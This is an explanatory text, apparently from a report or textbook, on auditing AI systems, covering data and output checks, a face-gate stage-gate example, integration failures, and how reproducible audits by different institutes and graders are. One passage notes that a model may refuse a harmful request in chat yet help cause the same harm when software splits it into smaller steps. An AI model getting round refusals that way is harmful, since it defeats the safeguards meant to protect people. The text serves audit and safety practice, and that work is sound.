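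Format and range checks are simpler. Software rejects a form with letters in the income box, a date of birth in the future or a negative rent. It can also compare fields and flag, for example, a tenant who reports no rent. These checks work on every record and take almost no effort to run, but they catch only impossible or odd values. If an applicant enters a monthly income of 1,500 in a box for annual income, the figure may be within the permitted range even though it is a twelfth of the correct amount.

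Data can also be correct but too old. Farley and Lansang (2025), in a law journal article also called *AI Auditing*, imagine an insurer whose software charges more in certain parts of town. The auditor finds that the software relies on records from when many young drivers lived there and had more accidents. Every record could pass a format check. A control on the age of the records would have caught the problem, such as requiring a written reason to use accident records more than three years old.

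To check how well the data cover each group that the system will serve, the auditor counts the group's records and compares the counts with the expected users. For the face gate, the groups might include people of different ages and skin tones, people who wear glasses, and people who arrive after dark. The auditor also counts combinations of groups, because a dataset can contain plenty of older people and plenty of darker-skinned people but hardly any older darker-skinned people. Good coverage makes it possible to measure each group's error rate, though it doesn't guarantee that the rates will be equal. Kim and colleagues include representativeness in their grading of data, along with missing information, noise, the period covered and the delay before new data arrive.

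Labels are the answers attached to the data, such as "same person" for two photographs. The usual check is to have two people label a sample independently and send disagreements to a third. A supervisor can also slip in items with known answers to test the labellers. Labels need to be much more accurate than the system being tested. Suppose one in 1,000 of the gate's "different people" pairs really shows the same person, perhaps because an employee changed their name and has two files. A perfect matcher would match those pairs, and its measured false match rate would be about 0.1%. If the limit is also 0.1%, label errors alone would bring a perfect matcher to the limit.

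Leakage means that test cases, or information about them, have reached the training data. The model can then score well by remembering. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on new cases and 99% of the time on cases from its training data. If a fifth of the test cases have leaked, its score will be

0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 99% = 87.8%

which would pass a limit of 87% that the model should fail. Comparing fingerprints finds exact copies, but a cropped photograph has a different fingerprint, so developers also need to search for close matches. For faces, they should divide the data by person. If one photograph of an employee is in the training data and another is in the test, the test doesn't show how well the gate handles strangers to the model. For a system that predicts future events, they should train on earlier years and test on later ones.

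The way researchers build a test can also contaminate it. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) compares eight face recognition systems. The researchers had used one of them to build the test set, and they warn that that system's results are therefore optimistic.

### Checking what comes out

The basic output control is a held-out test, which uses cases that the developers set aside before training. The test becomes less reliable with repeated use. A team that tests twenty versions on the same cases and keeps the best one has partly selected for luck, even if no test case entered the training data. For this reason, in the table, someone outside the development team holds the test set, and they should open it only when a version is ready for the gate. Testers should also report errors separately for each group, for reasons explained in the discussion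 of the face gate.

Calibration can be checked in systems that output a probability. Suppose the benefits office adds a model that estimates the chance that an applicant's stated income is wrong. If the model is calibrated, about 200 of every 1,000 forms scored at 20% should have the wrong income. If 350 do, the model understates the risk, even if it ranks the forms in the right order, and the office would assign too few caseworkers. Calibration can also hold overall but fail within groups. If half of the forms scored at 20% come from a district where 10% are wrong and half from one where 30% are wrong, the overall rate is still 20%.

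A building owner who uses a face matcher usually has only the threshold to calibrate, because the matcher's similarity score is not a probability. A court needs what forensic examiners call a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score would be if the two pictures showed the same person than if they showed different people. A badly calibrated ratio would overstate or understate the evidence.

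Other tests change an input in a way that should not change the answer. The tester swaps the applicant's name on a benefits form, brightens a photograph slightly or rephrases a question about refunds. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, because any difference between the two answers is suspicious. The tester can also make a change that should matter, such as raising an income above the limit, and check that the answer changes.

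A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the tester must allow for that variation. Suppose rephrasing changes the substance of the answer to 36 of 300 questions, or 12%. If asking the original question twice also changes 24 of the 300 answers, or 8%, the new wording accounts for only about 4 percentage points. These tests also can't detect consistent errors, so a model that wrongly tells everyone that refunds are impossible would pass.

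The last output control is a filter that checks each answer before the customer sees it and blocks any that break a rule. Some filters look for patterns, such as a string of digits in the form of an account number. Others are trained models that estimate whether a text is abusive or dangerous. A similar filter can check the customer's message before it reaches the system.

A filter can miss bad answers and block harmless ones, and when bad answers are rare, most blocked answers may be harmless. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers a month contain another customer's data. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will stop 95 leaks, miss 5 and block about 500 harmless answers. Only about one in six blocked answers is a real leak. The company has to decide whether that is acceptable and record both error rates.

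Developers also have to test the system again after they add a filter. Farley and Lansang describe an imaginary news site whose AI tool places reader polls in articles. The supplier knows that the tool writes offensive polls, so it bans certain words, but it never tests the tool again. The tool then writes a poll asking readers to guess how a woman died, without using a banned word. A similar real case occurred in October 2023, when a poll generated by Microsoft appeared beside a *Guardian* article about a woman's death and asked readers what they thought had caused it. For the same reason, the paper on internal audit tells auditors to check whether a repair removes the cause of a fault or only blocks the requests that revealed it.

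### A stage gate for the face-matching system

Suppose the supplier of the face gate delivers a new version, and the building's owner is deciding whether to install it. Before testing, the owner sets two limits. The gate may match no more than 0.1% of strangers to another person's pass, and may wrongly refuse no more than 1.5% of employees' attempts to enter. All the figures in this example are invented.

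The tester starts with the input controls, confirming that the software is the version the supplier proposes to install, that the photographs come from the building's own camera, and that two people have checked the labels. The tester also asks the supplier whether the training data included anyone in the photographs.

Next, the tester sets the threshold. With 50,000 pairs of photographs of different people, a false match rate of 0.1% allows 50 false matches, so the threshold is the 50th highest similarity score. The forensic study sets its thresholds in much the same way, one for each type of image, such as passport photographs or video, and then calculates each group's error rates at those thresholds.

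A face recognition system should apply the same threshold to everyone, as the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 recommends. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) follows the standard, but also reports results with a separate threshold for each group, chosen to maximise that group's accuracy. It warns that these separate thresholds make a system look fairer than it is. A real gate would have to know each person's group before it could apply them.

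The tester then records 10,000 entries by employees using their own passes. Members of a larger group make 9,000 of these entries, and members of a smaller group make 1,000.

| | Entries | Wrongly refused | Rate | Against the 1.5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 9,000 | 90 | 1.0% | Pass |
| Smaller group | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% | Fail |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 120 | 1.2% | Pass |

The overall rate is an average weighted by the size of each group:

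0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 3% = 1.2%

If the owner had applied the limit only to the overall rate, the new version would have passed, although it refuses the smaller group at twice the permitted rate. It could have been much worse. With the larger group at 1%, the smaller group's rate could rise to 6% before the overall rate went above 1.5%:

(1.5% − 0.9 × 1%) ÷ 0.1 = 6%

The smaller the group, the less its refusal rate affects the average. If the group made up only 2% of entries, the gate could refuse its members 26% of the time and still pass. The limit therefore has to apply to each group separately, with enough entries from each that chance is unlikely to explain the result.

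Even the 3% may be too low, because the false non-match rate leaves out attempts where the software can't find a usable face in the picture and so makes no comparison. The forensic study records these failures separately for each group. If they affect 2% of the smaller group's attempts, and the gate refuses 3% of the rest, it turns away about 4.9% in total.

The false match rate depends on how a test pairs people. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025), which tests commercial services from outside, pairs each person only with strangers from the same demographic group, because they are the hardest to tell apart. A test that pairs people at random will include many easy cases, such as a young woman and an old man, so it will underestimate how often a system would accept a thief who picks the pass of someone similar.

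The new version fails, so the gate record should be marked "block", with the smaller group's rate as the reason. The owner can't fix this by lowering the threshold, because the false match rate is already at its limit. The tester could repeat the test after the owner improves the lighting or takes new pass photographs.

Before blocking the update, the owner should also run the same test on the version already in use. If that version wrongly refuses the smaller group 4% of the time, blocking the update keeps the worse system in use. The owner could then install the new version, provided a receptionist is on hand to admit employees, and give the supplier a deadline for meeting the limit.

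### Rules, purchased models and general-purpose models

Most of these controls are meant for an organisation that collects data and trains its own model. None of the three running examples fits that description exactly. Officials wrote the benefits tree by hand, the building's owner bought the face matcher, and the customer-service company rents a general-purpose model.

| Control | Benefits tree | Purchased face matcher | General-purpose language model |
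|---|---|---|---|
| Data origin records | Record the rule behind each question | Buyer depends on the supplier | Possible for the company's own documents |
| Format and range checks | Yes | Yes, for image size and quality | Few, because customers write freely |
| Coverage of groups | In the test cases only | In the buyer's own test | In the test questions |
| Label quality | Applies to the list of correct routes | Applies to the buyer's test | Applies to the answer key and graders |
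| Leakage | No training data to leak into | Buyer takes new photographs | Tester writes new questions |
| Held-out test | Try all 1,024 combinations instead | Yes | Yes, one task at a time |
| Error rates by group | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the questions can represent the groups |
| Calibration | No counterpart | Only if the score becomes a probability | Only if the model states its confidence |
| Changed-input tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, allowing for random variation |
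| Filters in operation | Can send odd cases to a caseworker | Little to filter in "open" or "shut" | Essential |

The benefits tree can't memorise its test, but the test will still miss the tree's errors if the programmer works out the correct routes by reading the tree, because the test will contain the same errors. Someone else should work out the correct routes from the benefit rules.

A buyer can run most of the output controls but few of the controls on training data. The contract determines how much more the buyer can check. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires Canadian departments that license proprietary software for automated decisions to obtain every released version. The government must also keep the right to test the software for an audit or investigation, and to authorise outsiders to do so. Without such terms, a buyer may have only the supplier's marketing material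 as evidence.

General-purpose models add stages that the benefits tree doesn't have. The list of 19 stages includes pre-training on a very large body of data, fine-tuning for particular uses, further training on feedback from people or other models, and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The supplier does most of this work before it knows what the model will be used for, so "problem definition" happens first at the supplier and again at each company that builds a product. Leakage is also harder to rule out, because any test published online may be in the training data. A company that wants to know how well the model answers questions about its refunds should therefore write its own questions and keep them private.

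### Why passing every part does not clear the whole

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Davis and colleagues attribute them largely to failures of integration, the work of making separate parts function together. Boeing had updated the flight-control software and put it into service without adequate review, and pilots had no training in countering its errors. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this lack of training.

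Testing parts separately is misleading when the parts affect each other. Suppose a guard compares each person the face gate admits with the photograph on the pass. The gate wrongly matches 1 stranger in 1,000, and in a separate test the guard catches 9 in 10 strangers. At the gate, the guard will probably catch fewer than that, because the strangers who get through the gate probably look like the person on the pass. The share of strangers who get past both is therefore probably higher than the 1 in 10,000 found by multiplying the two error rates.

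*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) provides evidence of this effect. The researchers showed people pairs of faces that algorithms had wrongly matched at lower, medium and higher thresholds. As the threshold rose, the reviewers found it harder to see that the faces belonged to different people, because a strict algorithm's remaining mistakes tend to be close lookalikes. To use invented numbers, suppose a higher threshold in the building cuts the software's false matches from 10 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. If the guard used to catch nine of the ten but now catches only one of the two, one stranger still gets in. The software's test results have improved fivefold, but security hasn't improved and the gate turns away more employees. Only a test of the software and the guard together could reveal this.

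Davis and colleagues reviewed how often audits of AI consider these interactions. In November 2024 they searched six databases for documents that mentioned AI and auditing close together in the title, abstract or keywords. They could not search for "system integration audit" because few authors use the term. The search produced 4,182 documents, and they added 77 from their own collection. After removing duplicates and retracted papers, they screened the rest and kept 58 that examined connections beyond the model.

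They sorted these connections into three kinds. Parts of one system can fail to fit together, as when a data link garbles patient records sent to a diagnostic model. A system can fit badly into its surroundings, as when doctors misuse its recommendations. Two systems can also interact, as when a language model summarises patient records and another model uses the summaries to predict risk.

Even in these 58 documents, most of the measurement was conventional. Forty assessed technical performance, usually that of the model. Only six assessed compatibility (whether the connections between parts work), five completeness (whether a process has all the pieces it needs), and four oversight (whether someone clearly has the authority to intervene). Some authors claimed to have audited a system but had measured only the model. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification,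 and only about a quarter discussed a role for outside suppliers. The suppliers of general-purpose models and the companies that build on them rarely worked together to trace faults across their systems.

These figures reflect published research better than they reflect practice. Davis and colleagues searched academic databases up to November 2024 and excluded ISO and IEEE standards and anything not in English. A company might test integration thoroughly without publishing anything about it, but an auditor looking for an established method would still find little to copy.

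Brundage and colleagues list four ways in which an audit of one part can be accurate and still mislead people about the whole. For example, an auditor may examine only a company's most visible system, or check the security of its public product but not of its trade secrets. Configuration drift can make an audit misleading even about a single product. The model stays the same, but someone changes the instructions it receives, the filters, the documents it can search, the tools it can use or the rules that decide which model handles a request. An audit of the old configuration provides little evidence about the new one. All three running examples can drift. A manager might lower the face gate's threshold after complaints about queues, an official might edit an income limit in the benefits tree, or the customer-service company might connect its model to the order database.

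Comparing fingerprints of the tested and released models would not catch any of this, so the fingerprint has to cover the complete configuration, including thresholds, instructions, filters and document versions. Software can then compare the running system with the audited one every day and report any difference. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

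If a finding lapses, someone has to decide quickly whether the new configuration may run. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) argues that report-based methods such as SMACTR suit adoption decisions and periodic reviews, but can't give a prompt verdict on every change. A gate for frequent changes has to link its evidence to the current configuration and return a verdict within a set time. It also needs a "could not determine" option, or an out-of-date pass may stand by default. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) proposes that developers specify what each part must provide to the others, such as data in a given format, and keep a version history of these specifications. The gate would then reject any change that violates a specification, but the system's behaviour could still change while every specification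 is met.

Brundage and colleagues also warn against assuming that a system is safe because its parts are. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but help cause the same harm when other software has it carry out a long series of smaller steps. Conversely, strong controls around a risky model can keep the whole system fairly safe.

The customer-service system could fail in this way without anyone intending harm. Suppose the language model passes its tests because it answers politely and never invents an order. The order database passes because it returns the correct record for any order number. The filter passes because it blocks account numbers. After the company connects them, a customer mistypes an order number, the database returns a stranger's order, and the model gives the customer the stranger's name and address. Each part worked as tested, but none of the tests checked that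 customers could see only their own orders.

To find such faults, testers have to run the whole system on realistic tasks, including mistakes and attempts at abuse. They can't try every configuration, since even eight on/off settings give 2^8 = 256. Six well-chosen configurations cover every combination of any two settings, which will expose a fault that depends on two of them. A fault that needs three particular settings at once may still escape, so the operator also needs the logs, filters and off switch that the operation stage provides.

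## Would two auditors get the same result?

Two auditors should get the same result for the benefits tree. They will find the same errors if they try all 1,024 combinations of answers and read the benefit rules the same way. At the face gate, they will get slightly different error rates because they observe different entries. With the language model, they may reach opposite conclusions. The table lists six reasons auditors might disagree and how each applies to the three systems.

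| Source of disagreement | Benefits tree | Face gate | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation in the system | None | Light and pose differ at every entry | The same question can get different answers |
| Choice of test items | None, if the auditor tries every combination | Which employees, at what time of day | Which questions, in which words |
| Test settings and software | Very little | Threshold, camera, image quality | Instructions, randomness, limits on length |
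| Scoring | The benefit rules give the right route | The tester knows who each person is | People or other models have to judge free text |
| Silent updates | An official edits the tree | The supplier updates the software | The supplier replaces the model |
| The auditor's judgement | How to read an unclear rule | Which groups to compare | What counts as a harmful or wrong answer |

If one auditor runs the same script twice, the results can differ only if the system varies at random or has changed in the meantime. The questions, settings and answer key stay the same, so the auditor learns nothing about how much the result depends on them. Finding that out requires a second auditor to make those choices from scratch.

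### Random variation and the choice of questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently language models answer easy questions. It used 136 tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and each task had four closely related versions. The researchers asked 18 models every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get a whole task right, meaning four correct answers out of four on each of its versions, and the same five models averaged 86%.

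A model fails the whole task if any of the 16 answers is wrong, so small differences between models on single tries become larger on whole tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29 points behind on whole tasks. An auditor who asked each question once might therefore call the two models similar and disagree with an auditor who required consistency.

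Errors also cluster on particular questions. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 95.6% of single tries. If tries were independent, it would answer the same question correctly all four times in 84% of cases (0.956^4). It actually did so in 94%. An auditor therefore learns less from repeating a question than from asking a new one.

This affects how much evidence a test contains. The earlier test of the customer-service model asked each group's 300 questions five times, giving 1,500 answers per group. If the correlation between two answers to the same question is 0.5, those answers carry about as much information as

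1,500 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 500

separate questions. An auditor who treats them as 1,500 independent cases will report too small a margin of error.

A small change in a task's wording can affect the result more than repeating the test does. Among the 12 best models, failure on one version of a task only weakly predicted failure on the other three. In one task about the position of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions had a total of 11 wrong answers in 324 tries. Two auditors who each picked one version of that task could reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and each would probably reach the same verdict again if they repeated their test.

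Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these failure rates don't apply to everyday questions. The clustering of errors is still a good reason for auditors to write several versions of each question and publish them with the results.

### Settings and software: the joint testing exercises

Settings can change a result as much as the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 35% of Kelly and colleagues' tasks fully right at low reasoning effort and 68% at the maximum. A second auditor can't repeat the test from a report that names the model but leaves out the setting.

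The best evidence on how such choices affect official testing comes from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science), a group of government bodies that evaluate AI models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three published joint exercises, all of which used Moonshot and Inspect, two open-source programs for testing models.

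| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | US, UK and Singapore ran the tests | Singapore, Japan and the UK led; Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, and the US helped with analysis | Singapore and the UK led; Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea took part |
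| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models on fraud and data leaks, two on cybersecurity |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | Over 6,000 translated prompts, many seeking harmful help, in ten languages; cybersecurity tasks | 156 tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking challenges |

In the pilot, three institutes gave one model the same school mathematics problems. All three showed it eight worked examples first, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. Their scores still differed by more than 5 points. The institutes shared their code, read each other's transcripts, and traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to limits on how long the model could reason (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). After the correction, Singapore's score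 rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%. Repeating the test in Singapore alone would probably have produced another score near 90%. Even after the correction, with a pass mark of 95%, the model would fail the UK's test and pass the other two.

The reading test produced a larger gap, though no institute had made an error. The test includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model invents something. The UK gave the model basic instructions and scored it at 73.3. Singapore added four examples to basic instructions and got 77.5. The US told the model to reason step by step, spent time improving the instructions, and got 82.7. With a pass mark of 80, only the US would have passed the model. The American score is closer to the best the model can do, while the British score may be closer to what a user gets without special effort. An audit criterion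 has to specify which of these two kinds of performance is being measured.

For the cybersecurity part of the multilingual exercise, the institutes agreed on instructions and software before they began. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling their results.

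In the agent exercise, reported in full in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026), the UK, the EU and Australia varied the settings on purpose. The testers gave two models, E and F, ten attempts at each hacking challenge. One setting was temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on one set of challenges fell by 39%. Model F was much less sensitive, possibly because two of its other settings already restricted it to likely words. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models, but its data show that E was the sensitive one.) Two auditors who agree on a temperature may therefore still get different results if other settings that control randomness differ.

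Other changes mattered less than the testers expected. Doubling the amount of text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes. Removing one of the models' tools had no significant effect because the models worked around it. The choice of challenges mattered most. Model E solved about 68% of one set and 11% of the other, so two auditors using different sets could reach very different conclusions about whether it can hack.

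Testers' mistakes caused some of the failures. One challenge gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. A more capable model might have worked around these faults, but an auditor who blamed every failure on the models could have underestimated what both could do.

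The pilot remains the clearest test of reproducibility, because three institutes ran the same benchmarks and compared their scores. In the later exercises, Singapore ran most of the tests on harmful requests, fraud and data leaks, and the other institutes translated the questions and marked the answers. Adan and colleagues found that Kenya's institute wrote new tasks and marked answers in Kiswahili, but found no record that it ran a model. They conclude that the exercise doesn't show whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation on its own.

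### People and models as graders

Reading thousands of free-text answers takes people a long time, so auditors often use another language model to grade them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's grades in the multilingual exercise with those of people who knew each language. The two disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu answers, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, which the model grader passed because of the warning.

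Disagreement was higher in the agent exercise, although the models and tasks were also different. The graders had to judge everything an agent did, including its reasoning and its use of tools. One model grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts. People recognised the request as malicious, but the model graders classified it as harmless. The model graders were usually more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

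Percentage agreement can make graders look better than they are when most answers are fine. Suppose two graders each fail 5% of answers. If they chose those answers at random, they would still agree on

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far the graders get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is

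(95 − 90.5) ÷ (100 − 90.5) = 0.47

which is much less impressive than 95%. *IndicSafe* (2026), a study of model safety in South Asian languages, compared a model grader with 18 bilingual annotators on 3,000 answers. Kappa averaged 0.64, and many of the differences concerned borderline cases.

Adding more model graders helps only if they make different mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites research in which nine model graders from seven families amounted to roughly two independent votes. If all nine pass an answer, a reader of the audit report should give that less weight than nine independent opinions.

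Human annotators are also inconsistent. In the multilingual exercise, they occasionally changed their verdict when they saw the same prompt again. In the agent exercise, annotators could disagree about whether a record showed harm. Some forced every case into "pass" or "fail", while others were quicker to choose "not applicable". They also had to settle questions the instructions left open, such as whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

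After the multilingual exercise, participants asked the organisers to hide the model's grades from annotators to avoid influencing them. The organisers then put those grades outside the main marking sheet. Auditors measuring how well two graders agree should do the same, because a person who has seen the first grade is no longer judging independently.

### When the system changes between tests

Kelly and colleagues used the model Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select their questions. Before they began the final tests, Google withdrew it and redirected requests to its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers noticed and left the older model out of their results. An auditor who hadn't noticed would have published the new model's scores under the old model's name.

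A customer who rents a model can record the requests and replies, even though they can't fingerprint the supplier's copy. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that saves the model's name, the settings and the software version for each run, and logs a fingerprint of every request and reply. A second auditor can use these records to confirm that both audits sent the same requests. The replies may still differ, because some suppliers don't guarantee identical output even at the same settings. An auditor can also ask the system the same questions at the start and end of the audit. If the answers differ by more than random variation can explain, the system has probably changed.

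Small technical differences can affect individuals without changing the totals. Suppose a face gate's software runs on a new kind of chip and rounds its calculations slightly differently. It now refuses ten employees it used to admit and admits ten it used to refuse. The refusal rate is the same, so an audit of the rate would show no change. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of fairness audits, therefore counts changes in individual decisions separately from changes in group rates.

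### The audit as a hypothesis test

Two auditors who agree on the questions, settings and grading can still reach different verdicts by chance. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether evidence is strong enough to abandon a starting presumption. They also use this framing to work out how much access an auditor needs.

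They turn each criterion into a number, g, which is zero or less if the system complies. For a limit on the difference between two groups,

g = difference in error rates − allowed difference

The auditor can only estimate g from a sample, so the audit needs a rule for doubtful cases. Under a presumption of compliance, the system passes unless the evidence shows that g is above zero. Under a presumption of non-compliance, it fails unless the evidence shows that g is zero or less.

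The auditor can make two kinds of error, passing a system that doesn't comply (a false pass) or failing one that does (a false alarm). The auditor limits the chance of one error, usually to 5%, and looks for the test that best avoids the other. The auditor's presumption determines which error is limited. If the auditor presumes compliance, at most 5% of compliant systems will fail, but more non-compliant systems will pass when there is little evidence. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, at most 5% of non-compliant systems will pass, but a lack of evidence makes a company's system more likely to fail even if it complies.

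The auditor also has to make assumptions about where the evidence comes from, for example that the test questions resemble the ones customers ask. Two auditors who make different assumptions can apply the same statistical test to the same answers and reach different conclusions.

### How many cases does an audit need?

Suppose the customer-service model gives wrong answers to 5% of fluent customers and 8% of customers still learning English. An auditor who presumes compliance wants a 5% limit on false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting this gap. The usual formula for the number of cases per group is

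(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle part measures how much the results vary from sample to sample. The last part is the square of the gap, so smaller gaps need far more cases. To detect a difference between 5% and 6.5%, the auditor would need about 3,800 cases per group.

Even 1,055 cases per group leave plenty of room for disagreement. If two auditors each draw their own sample of that size, the chance that only one of them detects the gap is

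2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%

With 300 cases per group, each auditor has only about a 32% chance of detecting it. Both will miss it 46% of the time, so they may agree and be wrong.

The next table shows how the presumption affects the chance of passing. The fair system has a 5% error rate for both groups, and the unfair one has 5% for one group and 8% for the other. No sample can prove a gap is exactly zero, so under a presumption of non-compliance the company must show that learners' error rate is less than 3 points higher.

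| | Presumed compliant: passes unless the test finds a gap | Presumed non-compliant: passes only if the test shows a gap under 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Fair system, 300 cases per group | 95% | 52% |
| Fair system, 1,055 cases per group | 95% | 94% |
| Unfair system, 300 cases per group | 68% | 5% |
| Unfair system, 1,055 cases per group | 20% | 5% |

Neither company gains by providing more data under the presumption of compliance, just as the face gate's supplier would have benefited from testing less. Under the presumption of non-compliance, a fair company can raise its chance of passing from about 50% to 94% by supplying 1,055 cases per group instead of 300.

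Cen and Alur use this argument to criticise New York City's law on hiring tools. They say the law requires statistically significant audits but doesn't specify what the auditor should presume. If the auditor presumes compliance, employers have an incentive to release as little data as they can. The requirement may also be impossible to meet, because a statistically significant result can only reject a presumption. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair, and it is, no amount of data will produce a significant result confirming it.

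Presuming non-compliance can also fail a fair system, because a small company with few customers may be unable to collect enough cases to pass. The choice should therefore depend on which error does more harm and who can get the data more easily. For a benefits system, the office holds the records and a false pass could leave families without money, which favours putting the burden of proof on the office. *Same Model, Different People* includes a test that presumes non-compliance, treating two groups' selection rates as equivalent only if a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within 5 percentage points of zero.

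Auditors should also publish their estimates, because a verdict alone can exaggerate a disagreement. With 1,055 cases per group, one auditor might find error rates of 5% and 7% and pass the system, while another finds 5% and 7.3% and fails it. Chance alone could easily produce the difference between their results.

Most audits involve more than one test, which raises the risk of false alarms. If a system complies with all of 20 criteria, and an auditor checks each with an independent test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

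1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

Two auditors working separately would both report no faults only 13% of the time, and their false alarms would probably concern different criteria. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests, giving each a limit of 0.25%. The chance of any false alarm then falls to about 5%, but the auditor needs roughly 2,000 cases per group instead of 1,055 to have the same chance of finding a real gap.

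This remedy requires the auditor to know the number of tests in advance. Cen and Alur warn that auditors often don't, because they repeat audits and may choose the next test after seeing the last result. Reusing data also invalidates the usual guarantees. An auditor can reduce these problems by publishing the list of tests before starting and drawing a new sample for each audit.

### Training and accrediting auditors

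Statistics can't correct for an auditor who overlooks evidence. In December 2025 the New York state comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the hiring law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews. The 17 instances are unproven, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

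Software auditors differ as well. *ReproBridge* (2026) describes a trial in which two AI systems, Codex and Claude, checked whether other models had properly reproduced the results of research papers. Humans reviewed 818 of the outcomes and judged 39 invalid. Each auditor wrongly flagged 4 of the 779 valid outcomes, but Codex caught seven more of the invalid ones.

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) cites research in which detailed guidance brought AI reviewers closer to human judgements, although their conclusions still varied when they repeated an audit. The paper also describes organisers who declared a published result wrong, then withdrew the claim after finding that they had compared running times in different units. A second person checking the calculation might have caught the error before they published the claim.

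The joint exercises suggest that training should cover how to interpret the marking criteria. The institutes had detailed marking guides and discussed the criteria at length, but still found room for interpretation, even within one language. Seah and colleagues recommend settling ambiguous tasks before anyone starts marking. Trainees could separately mark the same set of difficult answers, compare their reasons and add their decisions to the guide. They should then mark a new set, because agreement on cases they have already discussed is weak evidence that they will agree on others.

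Accreditation checks the organisations that employ auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for AI certifiers, builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. It requires certifiers to be impartial, and BSI notes that it includes specific competence criteria for their staff. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025), accreditation bodies can assess certifiers against the standard, and so can other certifiers through peer assessment.

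These requirements should make certifiers' training and conduct more alike. But they concern process audits, so a certifier can meet them without showing that its staff and another firm's would measure the same error rate at a face gate.

Britain has tried to encourage independent auditors through industrial policy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy of the 2024 to 2026 Labour government, counted over 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, with about £1.01 billion in gross value added in 2024. It projected more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. Independent firms made up a relatively small part of the market. Growth would give companies more auditors to choose from, but they might choose the most lenient one unless accreditation sets a minimum standard.

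One direct way to check auditors would be to give several firms the same system, keep their results secret from each other and compare the reports. The network's pilot came close to this. If the organisers also planted known faults in the system, they could tell which firms were right as well as which ones agreed.

### Repeatable but wrong

Perfect agreement still wouldn't establish that a test is valid. Suppose a supplier tests the face gate in a bright laboratory and finds that it wrongly refuses 1% of employees. At the building's entrance after dark, the true rate is 4%. Every auditor who repeats the laboratory test will get about 1%. Increasing the number of entries from 5,000 to 100,000 reduces the margin of error from about 0.3 points to 0.06, but the result is still the wrong rate for the building at night.

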